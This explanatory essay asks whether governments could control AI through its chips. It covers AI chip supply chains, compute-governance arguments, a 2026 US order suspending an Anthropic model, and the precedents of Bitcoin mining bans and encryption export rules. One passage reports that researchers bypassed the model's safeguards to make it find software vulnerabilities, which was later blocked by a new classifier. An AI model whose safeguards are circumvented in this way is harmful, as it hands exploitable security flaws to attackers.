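# Why AI Computing Power Is Hard to Control, and Whether Governments Could Ban GPU Sales

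## What AI runs on and who makes the chips

Governments that banned GPU sales would be trying to control artificial intelligence through its hardware. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs for video-game graphics, but AI companies now use them, along with a few similar chips, for nearly everything they do. Some people say a ban couldn't work because AI is only information, data and computing, and has no central supply chain that anyone could shut down. Others answer that the chips behind advanced AI come from a handful of factories, which makes them easier to control than almost anything else in the field. Much of this disagreement depends on what goes into an AI model and where the chips come from.

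### Files and objects

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute, the three technical ingredients listed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Data is what the model learns from, such as text, images and code. Algorithms are the procedures, written as source code, that determine the model's design and how it learns. Compute is the computing power that carries out those procedures.

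Training produces a file of model weights, which are a very long list of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A trillion weights at eight bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so the file's size doesn't do much to prevent copying. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

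Data, algorithms and weights are files. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, which is why Sastry and colleagues consider all of them hard to control. AI is more than information, because it also needs compute, which comes from physical chips that somebody has to manufacture, ship, install and supply with electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks the industry, puts the power draw of a single AI chip at about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven.

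### Training, inference and the GPU

Training starts with weights set more or less at random. The software runs a piece of the data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, which for the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Engineers count the work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point.

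Inference happens after training, when someone types a question and the finished model computes an answer. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power of a training run, but there are many answers to compute. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between inference and research and training combined, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produced its models. A chip shortage would therefore hurt a company like this in its inference, experiments and final training runs.

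Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result is a sum of products, and most of these sums are independent, so thousands of small arithmetic units can compute them at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few dozen powerful cores and is better at long sequences of varied steps. Graphics chips (GPUs) suit AI because video games need the same kind of bulk arithmetic to calculate the colours of millions of pixels. Sastry and colleagues date the start of the current era of AI to about 2010–2012, when researchers began training models on GPUs.

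Besides doing arithmetic, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory over and over while the model writes an answer. At that stage, memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed, as Epoch AI explains in a comparison of Nvidia with its Chinese rival Huawei.

A gaming GPU can do the same arithmetic as a data-centre chip, and hobbyists run small models on one, but it has less memory and reads it more slowly. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, went on sale in 2025 at a list price of $1,999 with 32 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip, costs roughly $40,000 and has 288 gigabytes, which it can read at 8 terabytes per second, more than four times the gaming card's rate. Just holding the trillion-weight model described earlier takes at least four B300s or 32 gaming cards.

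The chips also have to exchange results constantly, because each holds only a slice of the model. Nvidia sells its data-centre GPUs in racks of 72, with dedicated links that move about 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Gaming cards have no such links and pass data through the computer's expansion slots at roughly 64 gigabytes per second, so a warehouse full of them would be of some use but a poor substitute for a data centre.

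### From the lithography machine to the server

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project the pattern of a circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That is about €240 million each. Those 17 brought in nearly half of the quarter's machine sales, and the other 104 machines sold were older types.

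Taiwan bought 32% of ASML's equipment by value that quarter, South Korea 31%, China 23% and the United States 13%. Export controls bar China from buying EUV machines, but its share is still large because it buys the older types. ASML cannot keep up with its orders. Its chief executive expects planned supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to order for 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

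The machines go to fabrication plants, and the plants that matter for AI belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). South Korea's Samsung came next with 5.9%, and China's SMIC had 5.4%.

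Those shares cover chips of every kind, including cheap ones for televisions and chargers, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Epoch AI finds that TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, whoever designed them. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, with others at various stages of development in Arizona, Japan and Germany. SMIC makes Huawei's chips, but with a process that fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest GPUs.

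AI has accounted for a minority of the advanced plants' output. The four big American designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The rest went into products such as phones, PCs and networking equipment. That share is rising, and TrendForce describes TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre lines as fully booked in mid-2026, mainly because of AI servers. Still, closing these plants to stop AI would also stop them from making chips for phones.

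Manufacturers cut the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Each logic die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which is made by stacking memory dies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States sell nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their rounded market shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so shares can shift quickly among the same three firms.

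HBM is now the most expensive part of an AI chip and accounted for about two-thirds of component costs by the end of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI described all three suppliers as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing HBM in small amounts. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for roughly 240,000 Huawei chips in 2026.

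Advanced packaging, which TSMC also does, is the manufacturing step that joins the logic to the memory. TSMC places the dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than a circuit board can carry. An Nvidia Blackwell GPU contains two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM joined this way. For some months around the start of 2025, packaging was the tightest constraint on AI chip production, and Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD took almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC has since expanded that capacity, but the same four companies still took 80–85% of it at the end of 2025.

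Those four customers, all American companies, design the chips. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it pays TSMC to make its designs. AMD does the same, as do Google, with its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon, with its Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, tracks these four and one other designer, Huawei. It leaves out smaller designers, but the five it tracks account for the large majority of the world's AI compute.

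Counting chips is misleading because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's researchers therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The H100 is a data-centre GPU that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on specifications, not measured performance, and leaves out memory and software. It probably overstates the usable computing power of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

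By late 2025 the five designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing power. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and Huawei to produce 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so its total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. These figures are estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports, and those for production still under way are forecasts. Even at the extremes of the estimates, Huawei's total would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

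Google is the more serious rival. Broadcom, the American company that supplies Google with finished TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Until recently, Google kept nearly all of its TPUs for its own data centres. A ban on sales would affect a company that designs chips for its own use differently from Nvidia, which sells them.

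Server makers then mount the chips on boards with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and assemble the boards into racks. More companies compete at this stage than at any other in the chain. Most of the large assemblers are Taiwanese, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, while American firms such as Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. A buyer who loses one supplier can go to another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that the assembler is often the chip designer's direct customer. A chip can therefore change hands again after Nvidia has booked the sale.

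### Who owns the compute

Most finished servers end up with cloud companies, which run data centres and rent out computing power over the internet. The largest are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Unlike the other four, Meta has bought chips mainly for its own use. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

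Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That figure is better read as a minimum, because it omits smuggled chips and the computing power Chinese firms rent from data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a separate estimate, which uses customs records to work out where the hardware went, regardless of who owns it. By that estimate, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself.

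The companies best known for AI own surprisingly little of this. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, among them CoreWeave, an American firm that specialises in AI chips. Epoch AI estimates how much the five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
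| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that outsiders can't be sure which was ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the five together were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute. Some of the rest serves the cloud companies' other customers. Google and Meta also use a lot of theirs to choose which adverts and posts people see, and both credit this work for recent growth in their advertising revenue.

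## Is there a supply chain to shut down?

The chips used for advanced AI have a supply chain. Sceptics argue that this doesn't help a government much, because AI also needs data, algorithms and weights, which are files and can't be blockaded. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has developed this argument more fully than most.

### Mueller's case against governing AI

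Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, argues that "AI" doesn't name anything a government could regulate. He says people use the label for a huge variety of programs that run on what he calls the digital ecosystem, which consists of computing devices, the networks that connect them, digitised data, and software. Chatbots, search engines, spam filters and banks' fraud detectors all need these four components.

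Mueller supports this with history. Scientists knew in the 1940s that computing could lead to automated control and machine learning, and primitive AI has existed since the 1950s. Later progress came from improvements in all four parts of the ecosystem. He also argues that every problem people now blame on AI came up earlier, as the internet and other computing developed. He therefore sees no clear line between AI and the rest of computing where a regulator could stop.

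Without such a line, governing AI means making rules for data, chip production, the internet, cloud companies and software all at once. In a later paper, whose abstract The Living Library reproduces, Mueller compared five proposals for governing AI with the four parts of the ecosystem. He concluded that any real attempt to control AI capabilities would require controlling every part, which he describes as "total control of distributed computing". No state has authority over the whole system, and states compete. Mueller therefore expects these plans to be unworkable, to concentrate power to an extraordinary degree, or both. He would rather regulate particular applications. For example, a government might set rules for software that screens job applicants without restricting the computers that run it.

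This is a more careful argument than the popular claim that AI is only information. Devices are one of Mueller's four parts, and he lists chip controls among what AI governance would require. By his reasoning, a GPU ban could still fail, either because the other three parts continued without the controlled devices or because the ban had to cover so many devices that it became a ban on computing.

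Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a reply from Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project (IGP), argues that a slowdown or pause would require every government and every computer company to take part. According to IGP, the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union don't trust each other enough to stop, would not welcome foreign inspectors, and would each have a strong incentive to cheat. Even if inspectors caught a large state cheating, nobody could force it to comply. IGP doubts that better inspection methods would change this. Its members once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that everyone knew what was needed but rival states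 would not commit to it.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues agree with the sceptics about files but disagree about chips, because they think compute has four properties that make it unusually easy to govern. In a short summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, four of the nineteen authors (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) point out that several of the nineteen worked at OpenAI and say it is healthy for readers to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

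Sastry and colleagues call large-scale AI computing detectable because outsiders can notice its physical traces. Their example is a 20,000-chip H100 cluster announced by Amazon. Every eight chips draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Its owner has to obtain permits and a large power supply, and satellites can photograph the building. An operator could try to hide the building underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. It is harder to tell what the computers are doing, because satellite photographs don't show it. Most large data centres contain mainly general-purpose hardware, and many AI and non-AI jobs run in the same building.

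AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it. Anyone who wants to run a program on an AI chip has to own or rent it, and the owner can cut off a customer by disconnecting the chip from the network. A chip also has limited capacity, so a company using all of it leaves none for anyone else. By contrast, a million people can read the same research paper at once.

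Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Nobody can measure a research team's talent that way. It is harder to measure how much computation the chips have done. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. Nvidia's H100 contains counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and they would be a weak safeguard against an owner who wanted to cheat. This matters less for a sales ban than for a limit on training runs, because officials enforcing a sales ban need to know how many chips a company sold and how fast they are, but don't need a record of every calculation.

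The last property is a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies control steps that nobody else can quickly take over. ASML's lithography machines are the clearest case. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer that loses access can't just pay another firm to make them. Concentration can fade, however, and Ansari thinks the period in which governments can use it is already getting shorter.

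Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI, and the trained models that result, on all four properties:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained models | Low | Medium | Low | High |

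These ratings are judgements made by people who favour governing compute, but at least one opponent shares them. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an article in the newsletter From the New World that opposes most AI regulation, agrees that governments could restrict hardware far more easily than data, research or trained models. It disagrees with Sastry and colleagues about what governments should do and whether they would stop at hardware.

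### Data, algorithms and published weights

The sceptics are mostly right about data. Developers collect most of it from the internet and public databases, and no company or country controls the supply. Some of it comes from identifiable suppliers, such as data labelling firms, which pay people to annotate examples or grade a model's answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that data labelling was a $5 billion business in 2023, with much of the work done in poorer countries. A government could regulate those firms, but once they have delivered the data, it can be copied like any other file.

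Algorithms are little better as a target. Researchers have published many of the important ones as papers and code, and the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s. Leading developers have since become more secretive, which makes their newest methods harder to copy, but the published ones remain available. From the New World says that banning algorithms would mean arresting people for posting research papers or code, which it considers neither legally nor politically feasible in the United States. Sastry and colleagues worry that rules against sharing information hold back people who obey the law but not foreign rivals or criminals.

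The claim that nobody can shut AI down comes closest to being true for models with published weights, because the developer can't recall the copies. Some of these models are very capable. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes Chinese developers as releasing open-weight models that rival Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Yet the weights are useless without hardware to run them. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips, and users can often compress a model to run on weaker machines. Inspectors could not easily find so little hardware. But serving millions of people takes thousands of AI chips in data centres. A ban on new chips would leave existing copies running but make it harder to add many more, although the spread of open weights would still weaken the ban.

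### The halt of Claude Fable

Many leading models are not available for download. The customer sends a question over the internet, chips in a data centre run the model, and the answer comes back. Because the customer never receives the model's weights, the company can end everyone's access at once. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or employees could steal the weights, and a stolen model would be about as hard to control as a published one. But as long as the weights stay on the company's servers, a government that can give orders to the company can stop the model, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026.

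Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It also gave a few cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, it received a US export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

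The government had not ordered a complete shutdown, but its order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans as well.

Anthropic is an interested party, but reporters at Reuters and Bloomberg saw the letter and describe the same order. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told the company it needed a licence before giving the models to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

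The accounts differ on the reason for the restrictions. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. In Bloomberg's report, he cited legal powers without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic also complained of a lack of detail. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

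On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time.

Lutnick may not have had the power to give the order. Lawyers at Mayer Brown call it unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed at once, so the episode is better evidence of how fast a company can stop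 a hosted model than of what American law allows. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers after the government merely asked.

A model that one company hosts can be switched off. Fable had users around the world, and it was gone within hours. Removing the ability that worried the government would have been much harder. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. To stop such work everywhere, a government would have had to restrict every company with a comparable model and everyone running an open-weight one.

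### Ordinary computers and AI chips

Sceptics can also point out that phones and laptops can run small AI models, and that their owners are far too numerous to supervise. Sastry and colleagues concede this. They consider it neither feasible nor desirable to regulate every use of AI, and would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from any controls. But they don't expect such devices to train or run the most powerful models, which need many chips with fast connections between them. Developers have been working on ways to train models across scattered machines, including the community-run projects described in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). If they succeed, compute will be harder to detect.

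Some dangerous models may also be small. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Its training took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. AlphaFold is a useful scientific tool, but a harmful biological model could be just as small, and controls strict enough to cover it would also cover many harmless projects.

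AI does have a central supply chain for advanced chips. Nearly all of them depend on ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Nobody can download a chip, and a company that loses its supplier can't copy the chips it already has.

AI compute consists of microchips, so the useful distinction for a government deciding what to control is between AI chips and the much larger number of chips that do other work. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* puts AI chips at about one in 400,000 of all chips produced. Production of AI chips has been growing fast, but even ten times that share would be only one chip in 40,000.

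This is a serious problem for Mueller's argument. He may well be right that no clear line separates AI software from other software, but the hardware for the largest models is much easier to identify because it consists of expensive, specialised chips that companies install by the thousand. A government could restrict those chips and leave phones, cars and office computers alone, even though some of the same factories make chips for all of them. It also wouldn't need to control all four parts of the digital ecosystem, because a developer with excellent data, published algorithms and a fast network still can't train a leading model without the chips.

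### How far the controls would have to reach

IGP's argument about cooperation is also weaker against a ban on chip sales than against a worldwide pause. A pause would need the consent of every country with a capable AI developer, while a sales ban could begin with the countries that host the key suppliers, mainly the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. India or Russia would have trouble buying the chips even if they refused to sign anything.

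China is the exception because it makes its own AI chips, though their combined computing power is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Even four governments may not agree, especially when their companies earn so much from the trade, but getting them to agree would still be a much smaller job than the one IGP describes.

Mueller's warning about concentrated power is harder to answer. Sastry and colleagues partly share it, listing threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the centralisation of power among the risks of their own proposals. Heim and colleagues add that "some things are better ungoverned". Their main safeguard is to apply controls only to industrial-scale computing. From the New World doubts that a government would stop there. It argues that a state that demands detailed records of something rarely leaves it alone afterwards, so a registry of chips would lead to control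 over how people use them.

This worry is worth taking seriously for a technical reason that Heim and colleagues point out: better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the computing power and money needed to reach any given level of ability. How much that matters depends on what the government fears. If it fears whichever models are the most capable at the time, chip controls could keep working for many years, because those models will probably keep needing more chips than almost anyone has. If it fears a particular ability, such as helping someone design a virus, the number of chips needed will fall every year. The government would then have to extend its controls to smaller clusters, then to gaming cards, and eventually to ordinary computers. At that point it would be attempting the total control that Mueller describes.

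## What bans on cryptocurrency and encryption achieved

People who doubt that governments could restrict AI often point to China's ban on Bitcoin mining, which Bitcoin survived, and to the United States' decades of trying to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. The comparisons make sense because both technologies consist largely of code that anyone can copy. Bitcoin is the closer match because, like AI, it runs on warehouses full of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity.

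### How Bitcoin works without any particular miner

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Thousands of computers around the world each hold a full copy of its ledger, which lists every payment. People and companies called miners compete to add the next block of payments to the ledger, and about every ten minutes one of them succeeds and earns a reward in bitcoins.

A miner's machine takes a proposed block, attaches an arbitrary number and runs the two through a hash function, a formula whose output looks random. If the output is below a target, the miner wins; otherwise, the machine changes the number and tries again. Nobody knows a useful shortcut, so a miner's chance of winning depends on how many guesses its machines make. The network's total computing power, or hashrate, was about 940 exahashes per second (EH/s) in mid-2026. One exahash is a billion billion guesses, so a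 block took more than 500 billion trillion guesses on average.

Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of mining every 2,016 blocks, or roughly every two weeks, to keep blocks ten minutes apart. If 38% of the computing power disappeared overnight, the rest would need about 16 minutes for each block until the next adjustment, when mining would become easier and the interval would return to ten minutes. Each remaining machine would then earn about 61% more bitcoins than before, because the same rewards would go to fewer machines. Closing a mine therefore makes every other mine more profitable, which encourages someone elsewhere to plug in new machines.

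### China's mining ban

In June 2021 the Bitcoin network lost 38% of its computing power because China closed its mines. China had once hosted most of the world's mining, with a share of 75.53% in September 2019, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). Rauchs worked at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group that gets location data from mining pools, through which miners combine their work and share rewards. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) showed that China's share was already falling sharply before the crackdown. By June it was probably close to the 38% that the network lost.

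China's cabinet, the State Council, called for action against cryptocurrency mining in May 2021, and over the following weeks several provinces ordered mines to close. In September, national notices banned new mines and cryptocurrency trading. The government wanted to protect financial stability and save energy, according to the South China Morning Post (2025).

At first the ban seemed to work completely. The pools recorded no mining in China in July or August. The world's hashrate fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). But by 21 December it had almost recovered, to 193.64 EH/s, and it set a record of 248.11 EH/s the following February. Some Chinese miners had shipped their machines abroad. Between the end of April and the end of August, the American share of world mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's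 from 8.2% to 18.1%.

Mining then reappeared in the figures for China. The table gives Cambridge's estimates for 2021 and 2022, with some totals calculated from Cambridge's percentages. The later estimates are from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. They come from its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), except for China's share in spring 2026, which ForkLog reports from the same service.

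| Date | China's share | China (EH/s) | World (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 0% | 0 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | 137 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | 188 |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | 1,030 |
| Spring 2026 | 12.0% | 120 | 1,004 |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 | 940 |

The reported figure of zero was probably wrong, since nobody could have built that many secret mines between August and September 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many miners had never stopped, but had hidden their location by routing their internet traffic through other countries until they felt safe enough to use Chinese connections again.

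All these figures are rough. The mining pools in Cambridge's data covered only about a third of the network, and its map stops in January 2022. Hashrate Index combines private data with estimates, and its owner sells services to miners. The growth in China's hashrate since 2022 also overstates the growth in its electricity use, because newer machines make more guesses with the same power. Still, both sources point to a large illegal industry, as do the customers and accounts of Chinese companies. Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 30.3% of its 2024 revenue in China, up from 2.8% in 2022, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* (2025).

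The Chinese government is still trying to enforce its ban on mining. ForkLog links the drop in early 2026 to raids on miners in Xinjiang in December 2025. On 6 February 2026, eight Chinese authorities issued a notice that replaced the 2021 notice on trading and kept the mining ban. *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42* (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that officials must still find and close existing mines and may not permit new ones.

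How far the ban succeeded depends on what China wanted from it. The country no longer dominates mining, and anyone who mines there risks a raid. If the aim was to weaken Bitcoin, the ban achieved almost nothing after the first six months. It may even have harmed the global environment, since research cited by the Cambridge centre suggests that Bitcoin's footprint got worse when the miners moved.

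### Exchanges, services and Tornado Cash

Most people who buy bitcoins use an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Governments can put pressure on an exchange because it has staff, bank accounts and a licence it could lose. China prohibits the whole business. Its 2026 notice bars banks, payment firms and internet companies from serving cryptocurrency businesses. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) note in *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns* that a new rule also forbids overseas firms from serving customers in China without authorisation.

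The United States and most other large economies let cryptocurrency exchanges operate but make them identify their customers. In 2013 the US Treasury's financial crimes office announced that exchanges were money transmitters, which meant they had to register, keep records and report suspicious activity. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, told its members to make exchanges pass on the names of senders and recipients. Large exchanges cannot easily ignore such rules. Binance, the largest exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking American money-laundering and sanctions laws, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned and served four months in prison, though President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

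These rules make it harder to turn a large sum of bitcoins into dollars without giving a name, but they don't stop one person from sending bitcoins directly to another. Criminals have looked for ways around the rules, such as mixers, which hide the link between a payment's sender and recipient.

Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs on Ethereum, a network that can store programs as well as payments. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 units of Ethereum's currency, and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the same amount to a new address by giving a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. No employee handles the money. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change or remove the core programs, after which nobody could switch them off.

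On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. GitHub, a website where developers share code, immediately took down the project's pages, and Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, immediately froze the funds it could reach. Use of the mixer fell sharply, but its programs kept running, and anyone with technical knowledge could still send money to them.

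Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law allows the president to block property in which foreigners have an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership includes the ability to keep others from using it. Nobody could stop others from using Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs, so they weren't property and the Treasury couldn't block them. The court left it to Congress to update the law.

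The Treasury removed the sanctions on 21 March 2025, and a Texas judge then barred it from reimposing them. The appeals ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It covers only programs that nobody controls, and it doesn't protect the people who write them. A Dutch court sentenced one Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Later that month, a senior Justice Department official said prosecutors would not bring new unlicensed money-transmitting charges against developers whose software is truly decentralised and never takes custody of users' money.

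The Fifth Circuit's objection to sanctions applies to software running on a network with no operator. It would not apply to a GPU, because the owner can lock it away from other people. A published AI model is partly similar to such software, but each copy still runs on a machine that someone owns.

### Encryption and *Bernstein v. United States*

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the United States put it on the same export list as weapons, so Americans needed a government licence to send encryption software abroad. The rule mattered little while encryption's main users were soldiers and spies. By the 1990s, companies wanted to sell web browsers around the world, and the browsers needed encryption to protect credit card numbers.

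The government let companies export weak versions. A typical limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Every extra bit doubles the number, so a 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the country, has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. Netscape, the leading browser maker, produced a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers.

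Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export rules. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the email encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case without charges in 1996. The rules treated encryption code on a disk as a weapon but didn't restrict printed books. Zimmermann's supporters therefore published PGP's source code as a book, exported it legally, and scanned the pages into a computer in Europe.

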